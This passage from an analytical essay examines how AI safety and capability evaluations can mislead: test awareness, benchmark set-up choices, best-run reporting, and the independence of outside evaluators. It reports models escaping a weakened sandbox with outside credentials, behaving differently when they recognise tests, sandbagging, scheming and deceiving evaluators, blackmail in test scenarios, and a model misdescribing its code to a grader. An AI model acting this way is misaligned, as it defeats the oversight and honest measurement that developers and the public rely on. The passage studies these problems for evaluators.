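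cheema's main criticism is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either size or direction. Some of Anthropic's other results are hard to interpret without one. As Help Net Security also reports, the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The newer model may be better behaved, or it may have recognised more of the scenarios as tests.

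The results for Opus 5.5 are some evidence against the second explanation. Opus 5.5 has almost the same awareness figure as Mythos 5.1, but it went outside the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios. The awareness figures come from a different set of tests, so this comparison is inconclusive.

Anthropic has tried to measure the effect on some earlier models, including Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with content that seems fake or suspicious, and weakened those patterns while the model ran. According to a speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the model then mentioned being tested much less and misbehaved more. This suggests that the ordinary test had made the model look safer than it was, although weakening the patterns may also disturb other parts of the model's behaviour. OpenAI cites Sonnet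 4.5 and its own o3 as models whose awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Later cards differ in how much weight they give the problem. In the Opus 4.8 card of May 2026, Anthropic reported some concerning hints that the model was aware of being evaluated and reasoned about how its output would be graded, with "only modest behavioral effects". It reported that Sonnet 5 voiced awareness significantly more than earlier models. In its GPT-6.2 Astra card, as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also reported more signs of awareness than for GPT-6 Astra.

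All these measures may miss some test awareness. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The report also discusses "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test, for example to hide a dangerous capability, which would make its score too low. METR was mildly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR said it might worry more about a future model with few visible faults, since such a model might have learned to avoid detection.

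### Awareness can also lower a safety score

In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six models respected warnings less in the test. This is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that models behave better when they know someone is testing them.

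Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap between test and real use ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the agents mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, so models sometimes mistake real work for a test.

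The agents' success depended more on what they thought the test was about than on whether they recognised it as a test. Agents that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that guessed it was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, succeeded only 22.8% of the time. An agent that expects planted instructions has a reason to ignore text it comes across, including genuine warnings.

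A correlation of this kind could arise because harder cases lead to both wrong guesses and failures, so Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment that varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered that rate. This is better evidence than a count of how often models mention tests, although Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to the real ones only approximately and studied only six models.

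The result for Fable 5.2 may fit the same pattern. The sentence that reduced its cheating told the model that it was being tested and also that the benchmark measured agent behaviour.

A biased test can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on this test also tended to do better in real use. But a ranking isn't enough to set a guaranteed minimum, which depends on the actual rate. The gap between test results and real use varied by as much as 27 points across models, so an evaluator can't apply a standard correction.

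### When the model works on the test itself

A model can also affect the outcome before the test begins, by helping to build or repair it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively through Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure.

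Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the infrastructure that measures its capabilities. It did not believe this risk was significant for Opus 4.6, because it considered models trained under its current practices unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own and had found no evidence of such goals in this model. It also warned that teams under time pressure may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

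Critics called this reasoning circular, because the search for dangerous goals relied on tests that the model had helped to repair. They also pointed out that Anthropic promised to monitor the risk but named no specific safeguard. The reasoning isn't entirely circular, since Anthropic also drew on its staff's everyday use of the model and on outside tests, including those by the UK's AI Security Institute. But Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, got no meaningful result from Opus 4.6 because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

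Anthropic's two reasons also cover only a model with bad intentions, but an honest mistake could bias the score too. Engineers are most likely to look for a fault when a score seems too low. Suppose the shop assistant's model helps fix a checking program that rejects correct answers because of their format. It loosens the check, and the score rises from 95% to 97%. If the looser check also passes some wrong answers, no error message appears and nobody has a reason to look. The model may also build its own misunderstandings of the refund rules into the check. None of this shows that Opus 4.6's scores were wrong, and the card does not list the changes the model made.

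Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to reduce the risk. In November 2026 it published general advice on testing, *Building strong safety evaluations*, and described some changes to its own practice. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company had tightened the security of its test environments after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, and begun to monitor web-search tests in real time. These changes limit what a model can reach during a test, but they don't address whether the tested model may write or repair the test's code.

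### What evaluators can do

Evaluators should choose a main rule for scoring cheating attempts before they see the results, and publish the results under the other rules too. If all the rules give nearly the same figure, the choice of rule matters little. If the figures differ as much as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the result is inconclusive. Reporting how many attempts involved cheating, and on which tasks, also helps, because four cheating attempts on the longest tasks can matter more than forty on short ones. The evaluator can then repair the faulty tasks and run them again, which may replace some of the missing data.

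To find cheating, someone has to read the transcripts and compare them with what the model produced. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Fable 5.2, the grader at first seemed wrong because the model's explanations sounded honest. On a closer look, peralice found that the numbers the model described were slightly different from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. People can read only a sample of the transcripts from a long test, and that sample should include successful runs as well as those a program has flagged.

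Evaluators can measure how a model's knowing it is being tested affects its results by running the same tasks with and without a statement that they are a test, and by varying the stated purpose. If the results differ greatly, the score may not carry over to real use. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it will, because the model may have recognised the test in both versions.

A more direct approach is to build the test from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated replies from an agent's tools can still reveal that the situation is artificial. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators usually can't get such conversations because they are private. The shop owner is better placed than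 most outsiders to run this kind of test because the owner has last month's customer emails.

If the evaluator can finish and freeze the test's code before the tested model is available, the simplest approach is to keep the model away from that code. When something breaks during the run, a person or an unrelated model can fix it, and someone who understands the code can review the change. The evaluator can also run the repaired program on old answers that people have already marked. If the repair changes any of those verdicts, someone should find out why before the new score is published.

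## When the developer measures its own model

Even if the tested model never accesses the test's code, the developer's staff still decide how to run the test and which results to publish. Those decisions can change a score by several points without anyone making a false statement. If the support company ran its thousand questions five times and put the best result on its website, "97% accurate" would be true of that run but would overstate the assistant's usual accuracy.

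### One benchmark, many set-ups

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of a bug and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Anthropic changed how it ran this benchmark in nearly every release from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7, while OpenAI used one set-up throughout, which differed from all of Anthropic's.

| Model | Set-up for SWE-bench Verified |
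|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of the 500 problems, with a command-line tool, a file editor and a planning tool |
| Claude 4 models and, apparently, Opus 4.5 | All 500 problems, no planning tool, reasoning off; average of 5 runs for Opus 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning on; average of 25 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 runs |
| OpenAI's models from o3-mini onwards | 477 of the 500 problems; average of 4 runs where OpenAI gave details |

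Some of these changes matter more than others. Switching on reasoning or removing a tool can raise or lower the score, while averaging 25 runs instead of 5 makes the average steadier but doesn't tend to move it up or down. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 listed the model's score beside that of Opus 4.5, but only the newer model had been allowed to reason, so a reader could not tell how much of the difference came from reasoning and how much from a better model.

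When a developer leaves out problems, a reader can at least put limits on the effect. According to *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a set of notes on those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63.7% of 489 problems. If it had failed all eleven missing problems, its score on the full 500 would have been 62.3%, and if it had solved them all, 64.5%. OpenAI left out 23 problems, so the range is wider. A model that solves 75% of the remaining 477 would score between 71.6% and 76.2% on the full set, a range wide enough to reverse the order of two models a point or two apart.

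The number of attempts made a larger difference. In the same notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 70.3% when Anthropic let it make several attempts in parallel and ranked them, 6.6 points more than without the extra computing. Both figures are true. The lower one describes what a customer gets from an ordinary run, and the higher one describes what they could get by paying for several attempts and having a good way to choose among them. Anthropic's announcement included a bar chart showing the model as the best available on this benchmark and referred readers to an appendix for the details.

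Companies often base their scores on different numbers of tries. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news item on the same release, lists 84.8% on GPQA-Diamond for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a mode that follows several lines of thought in parallel, and 84.6% for Grok 3 beta, which answered each question 64 times and took the most common answer. The 0.2-point gap is almost no evidence of which model knows more science.

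Giving a model fewer attempts on a test for a dangerous ability makes it look safer. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. Someone who wants to misuse a model can usually try more than once, so the second figure was more relevant to safety.

The harness and the safeguards can differ too. R&D World (2026) lists scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%, but GPT-5.5 ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness. Fable 5's score also includes work by the older Opus 4.8, which takes over a task when a safety filter stops Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, reports that this happened in 20.9% of the Terminal-Bench trials.

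Outside evaluators also have to decide whether to count a substitute model's successes. The testing firm Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5.1 with two older Claude models as substitutes for tasks it refused (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when Vals AI counted the substitutes' successes and 79.03% when it counted all refused tasks as failures. Vals AI published both figures, so a buyer can pick the one that matches the product.

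Even the wording of a prompt can change a ranking. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can search or sort it by meaning. Language models wrote roughly 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks, and the researchers checked by hand that the prompts made sense. Most models' published scores were above their median scores on these prompts. One model, bge-large, rose from fifth place to third when it got its best prompt and its rivals kept their default prompts.

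But some published scores for bge-large and its sister models were well below what a typical prompt produced, so developers do not always choose prompts to their own advantage. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also point out that a developer may gain an advantage without intending to, by reporting the prompt that worked best during development. All six models are small, and larger ones may be less sensitive to prompt wording.

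### Reporting the best run

Suppose a model averages 80% on a test, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The developer runs the test five times and publishes the best result. If the runs are independent and normally distributed, the highest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected published score is about 82.9%, a gain of 2.9 points. The average gain is 1.4 points with two runs and 3.8 with ten.

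A rival with an equally good model might publish the average of its five runs. That average will be close to 80%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so one model will usually appear better than the other. The same arithmetic applies if a team tries five equally good prompts once each and keeps the best score.

Averaging, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, prevents this gain as long as every run is included. Before a release, a computing fault may spoil several runs out of ten, and the team may average the rest. This is harmless if the fault had nothing to do with the scores. But if someone decides which runs were faulty after seeing the scores, the average will tend to rise.

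### Choosing which results to publish

Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. That is only 10.3% of the more than 52,000 scores there would be if every developer had reported every benchmark. Much of the gap has an innocent explanation, since many benchmarks did not exist when the older models came out and running all of them would be expensive. But when a score is missing, a reader can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and left out the result.

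A developer can also test its model on a different part of a benchmark from the one used by the official leaderboard. *Made in Hungary* (2026), a critical review of Hungarian language models, reports that the developers of the Racka model tested it on a benchmark's public validation questions, while the leaderboard uses a separate, hidden set. The developers disclosed this only in a table caption, and a reader who compared their scores with the leaderboard's would have been comparing results on different questions.

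Retiring a benchmark is also a choice, and it can look suspicious if the developer was falling behind on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting that test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct fixes. OpenAI picked these problems because a model had trouble with them, so that percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. The reviewers found faults in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%.

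OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem texts, which suggests that all three had seen some of them in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement even though, as the newsletter Latent Space noted, its own models did not lead on that benchmark, so self-interest is a poor explanation for the decision.

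OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least about a tenth of the benchmark. Some of the tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

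### Revising the model until it passes

Developers test saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, many times during training. If a checkpoint fails a safety test, the developer changes the training and tests the next one. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes eventually passing the test weaker evidence of how the model will behave in other situations.

In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 50 behave well in general and 50 have a hidden fault. The well-behaved models always pass the developer's test, and a faulty one passes 10% of the time by luck. If the developer tests each model once, 55 pass and 50 of those are well-behaved, so a model that passed has about a 91% chance of being well-behaved.

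Now suppose the developer revises the 45 models that failed until they pass. In 15 of them the revision removes the fault, and in the other 30 it corrects only the behaviour in the tested situations. All 100 models now pass. The revisions have raised the number of sound models from 50 to 65, but the chance that a model that passed is sound has fallen from 91% to 65%.

A fresh test would restore most of the lost information. If it also catches 90% of the faulty models, about 68 or 69 of the 100 will pass it, and 95% of those will be sound. The developer can use the test this way only once, and needs another fresh one after revising a model in response to a failure.

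Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing it. Anthropic kept training the model and believed the final version would do better, but Apollo did not test it. Critics argued that a developer who keeps revising a model until it passes the tests will always end up with one that passes, whether or not it is safe.

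Anthropic researchers who had worked on the tests replied that this was not quite right, because they had mostly searched for new kinds of bad behaviour instead of rerunning a fixed list, and they gave less weight to tests whose results had already guided the training. They had also left one of the most alarming behaviours, a tendency to blackmail in certain scenarios, without a targeted fix, because a narrow patch would have hidden it without showing what caused it. They accepted that they had not held back any test until the end. Searching for new faults also only partly answers the criticism. If a developer revises the model until its best searchers find nothing, the result is mainly evidence about what those searchers can find, and the model may still have faults they miss.

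### How developers' scores compare with outside runs

If developers routinely inflated their scores, an outsider who repeated the tests should get lower ones. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA-Diamond by comparing published scores for eight models with those from its own runs. The table's last column gives the smallest difference that Epoch AI would have counted as statistically significant, 1.96 times the standard error of its own score.

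| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
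| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the eight differences was significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The comparison rules out gross exaggeration, because a developer that had added ten points to its score would have stood out.

It is much less informative about small gains. For GPT-5, only a difference of more than about 4.3 points would have registered. If OpenAI had published the best of five runs and gained 2.9 points that way, Epoch AI's test would have had only about a one-in-four chance of noticing. (There is no evidence that OpenAI did so.)

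Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven scores come from the developers. Six of the seven are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points in the developers' favor. If the errors in the seven comparisons are independent, chance alone could easily produce an average difference of that size. If published scores were as likely to be too low as too high, a split of at least six to one in either direction would occur about one time in eight.

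The true uncertainty may be smaller than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's standard errors are about as large as one would expect if they include the effect of chance in which questions were chosen for the test. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so much of that effect cancels out when their scores are compared. Comparing the answers to each question would be more sensitive, but Epoch AI would need the developers' individual answers to do it. Even a real gap of 1.1 points would not show bad faith, since the developers may know better prompts for their own models.

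The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one model per developer, and all eight models date from 2025 or earlier. GPQA-Diamond needs no tools or judge, so a developer has fewer choices about how to run it than with an agent test. A developer could still raise its score by asking the model each question many times and taking the most common answer, but Epoch AI found no evidence of this in the eight scores.

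### What the wider record shows

For most other scores, nobody can make even this comparison. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks as of June 2026. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. That party was often an outsider; third parties produced 87% of the results for GPT-5, for instance. The 98.2% figure therefore means that a second measurement is rarely available to check the first, not that most scores come only from developers.

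Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had published a score for the same model, benchmark and measure. In 94 of them, or 51.9%, the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, which is 5 points for a percentage. This looks like a striking contrast with Epoch AI's findings, but several things weaken it:

- The 181 groups are a small part of the record. Among all the combinations of model and benchmark with results from several parties, 7.2% showed such a gap.
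- The 5% threshold takes no account of chance. If two honest evaluators' results each have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, they will differ by more than 5 points about 16% of the time.
- The software that decided whether two results belonged to the same benchmark was right only 77.4% of the time in a check by hand. Some of the gaps may therefore be between different tests.

A gap between two scores also does not show that either is wrong. Some of the largest gaps are between two outside evaluators. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models. Neither organisation developed Llama 3.2, so the 41-point gap is not evidence about developers.

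In their audit, Reuel and colleagues checked the documentation for 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported. They looked for basic settings, such as how much randomness the evaluator allowed and how long an answer could be. The developers' records contained 0.0% of these details and the outsiders' 16.6%. Some developers may have described their settings in a document that the database did not capture, so the real difference is probably smaller. But the outsiders' records also lacked most of these details, so having an outsider report a score does not guarantee that anyone could repeat the test.

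Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The harness matters most in agent tests, so a second measurement would be especially useful there.

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, November 2026) reviewed a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Eight of the reports included a third-party evaluation. In eight, the developer had rerun the competing models under a single set-up, and in 22 it had copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports. Language models classified the reports and no person has checked their work, although a program confirmed that every quotation they relied on appears in the reports.

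Outsiders can test an open-weight model whenever they like, so a third-party evaluation may exist even if the report doesn't include one. The copied scores are a greater concern for a reader comparing models. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 also uses figures from competitors' own publications, according to Digital Applied. An advantage of copying is that each competitor has had the chance to show its model at its best. A developer that reruns a rival's model uses the same harness for both but may put less effort into getting good results from the rival's. Neither method is completely fair, so the report should at least mark the copied scores.

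### What developers can do that outsiders often cannot

Developers have good reasons to test their own models, and some of these tests would be hard for anyone else to run. They can test checkpoints during training, when a fault is still fairly easy to correct, whereas an outsider who first sees the model a week before release can usually only warn about the fault.

Developers can also test the model without its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 against 84.3% for Fable 5. Anthropic could measure both and attribute the difference to the safety filter. When Vals AI tested Fable 5.1, it had to work around the refusals and could not see how the model would have done without them. A filter that blocks a test for a dangerous ability can keep evaluators from finding out whether the model has it.

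Developers have not always been better at elicitation than outside evaluators, even though knowing their own models should help. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks created by METR, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from the model known informally as Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's tests of hacking ability with better elicitation, the result on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%.

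These cases all involve abilities that could be dangerous. A low score on such abilities suits the developer, because a high one might oblige it to add expensive safeguards or delay the release. On an ordinary coding benchmark, a high score suits the developer, so it has every reason to get the most out of its model. Self-interest may not have caused the weak elicitation, since good elicitation takes time and teams are busy before a release. Still, the difference in incentives suggests that a reader should treat a developer's high score on a coding test as close to the best its model can do, and its low score on a test of dangerous abilities as possibly too low. A result that goes against the developer's interest deserves more trust than either.

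### Correct scores and unsupported conclusions

Some errors in developers' reports are factual mistakes that are easy to correct once someone notices them. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic corrected several charts that named the wrong model. It also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on a test of running a simulated business.

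A conclusion that does not follow from correct scores is harder to deal with. In 2025, a critic argued that this was the main weakness of the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests the company reported. OpenAI still concluded that its models had not crossed its threshold for high biological risk, and did not explain how the scores led to that conclusion. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant. An outside laboratory could have reproduced all these scores without being able to check the conclusions.

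The evidence for 2026 is more piecemeal, but it suggests that the criticism still holds in part. Anthropic now gives more of its reasoning, as it did when it rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, and outside organisations have reviewed some developers' risk reports. But the old problem recurs in the same card, which cheema criticised for not estimating how test awareness changes the model's behaviour. Even if the awareness figures are accurate, readers cannot tell from them how far to trust the safety results.

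Reports on open-weight models have a similar gap between scores and conclusions. Türkoğlu reviewed 40 reports and found 73 claims of a new design or training method. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison of the model with and without the new feature, and 34 came with no comparison at all. A model may well have scored as high as its developers reported, but without a controlled comparison, the score doesn't establish that the new feature was the reason. Only two of the reports date from 2026, so the review is weak evidence about the latest practice.

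Medicine has a much longer record of companies testing their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached a favourable overall conclusion 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if half of the studies with other funding found a product effective, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

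The usual checks on a trial's methods did not explain the difference, and the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often. Companies may have compared their products with weaker treatments, or may have paid mainly for trials of products that already looked promising. Both practices have close parallels in AI, where developers choose which rivals and benchmarks to show. The ratios do not carry over to AI, because they measure how often studies favoured a product, not by how much, and because an outsider can repeat many AI tests in a few hours, while a drug trial may take years.

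## What makes an outside evaluation independent

Even when an outside evaluator runs the test, the developer may still control the evaluator. Suppose the support company hires a laboratory to check its 97% figure. The company could pick a laboratory that rarely finds fault, ask it to test only questions about delivery times, give it two days with the assistant, and keep the right to approve the report. Even if the laboratory did flawless work, the shop owner would learn little about the assistant.

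To judge an outside evaluation, a reader needs to know who paid for it, who set its scope, who granted access and who decided what to publish. In IEEE's terms, payment affects financial independence, control over scope and publication affects managerial independence, and access limits how technically independent the evaluator can be.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different arrangement.

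The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one group under the old system. For the other group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat a random selection of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also linked the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. If every plant the auditors failed was over the limit, 52 of every 93 plants they passed should have failed. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not.

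The plants with the reformed audits also cut their pollution, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution across plants followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment. The repeat measurements may have caused much of it, since an auditor who expects to be checked has a reason to be honest whoever pays. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators, and the effect may differ in size for them. But an AI developer that chooses its own evaluator can replace a strict one, just as the Gujarat plants could.

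### Who pays

METR takes no payment for its evaluations. Donations fund it, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units by which they normally bill for use. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It therefore doesn't need developers' fees, but it does need continued access to their models. A developer that dislikes a report can end that access, which would hurt METR much as losing a client hurt an auditor in Gujarat.

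In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) also distinguish grants from credits. They count an evaluator with a philanthropic grant as controlling its resources for as long as the grant lasts, but one that relies on a provider's credits as having only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the resources had at most partial independence. This result follows partly from the researchers' definition of independence, which includes the ability to keep testing later models.

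Anthropic also pays for some of its outside evaluation. Under a deal with the consultancy Accenture, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is due to evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) cite the deal as a case in which the developer commissions and pays for the work, and warn that such arrangements can create conflicts of interest. Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner, so a harsh report could put their other business at risk as well as the evaluation fee.

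A possible takeover creates a different financial tie between an assessor and a developer. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The newsletter thezvi relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values being a separate company, but a company in that position might still want to stay on good terms with a potential buyer.

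Friendships can also influence an evaluator, even without payment. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments, so readers can discount a finding but don't know by how much.

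### Who sets the scope and grants access

Recent agreements differ most in what the evaluator may examine and for how long.

| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, June 2026 | Mainly METR's own software tasks | The final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning, all through an online interface | OpenAI had to approve the post |
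| SecureBio for Anthropic, October 2026 | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Limited | Anthropic has to approve |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Company laptops, office space and internal systems for six people | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Four claims about whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for a team of six over four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
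| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and test results for six weeks | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. An evaluator in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. One in the middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, where it has roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

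UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. An evaluator who can request only the documents on an agreed list has to know in advance what to ask for, but an employee may mention in casual conversation an incident the evaluator had never heard of.

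Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive had proposed the idea, Gyges made the main objection to this comparison, which is that a bank cannot send its inspectors home but Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job. The terms agreed in October gave METR more freedom to publish than Gyges may have expected, but no legal power to stay.

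OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September 2026. thezvi argues that the November agreements fall well short of employee-level access. The assessors stay for only a few weeks or months, cannot read the company's internal chat and can talk to only some of its staff. None of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promise to the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge.

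OpenAI's agreement with METR shows how a developer can limit the scope of an evaluation without interfering in its method. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. But it had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. If the worst behaviour came from a different run, METR could miss it even if its methods were sound. The two organisations have agreed in principle on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

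A narrow scope has some advantages. Apollo Research will test four specific claims, including that training did not reward models for working against OpenAI, and readers will be able to see which held up. A team of six with four months to examine everything might produce only general impressions. The agreements are also pilots, and thezvi, despite the criticism, calls the four assessors good choices and is glad the work is happening at all.

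Developers also have a real security concern. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out its size and some of its design. An evaluator who works with several companies could also unintentionally carry ideas between them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think technical safeguards and confidentiality agreements can probably manage these risks, as they do in other industries.

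### Who decides what is published

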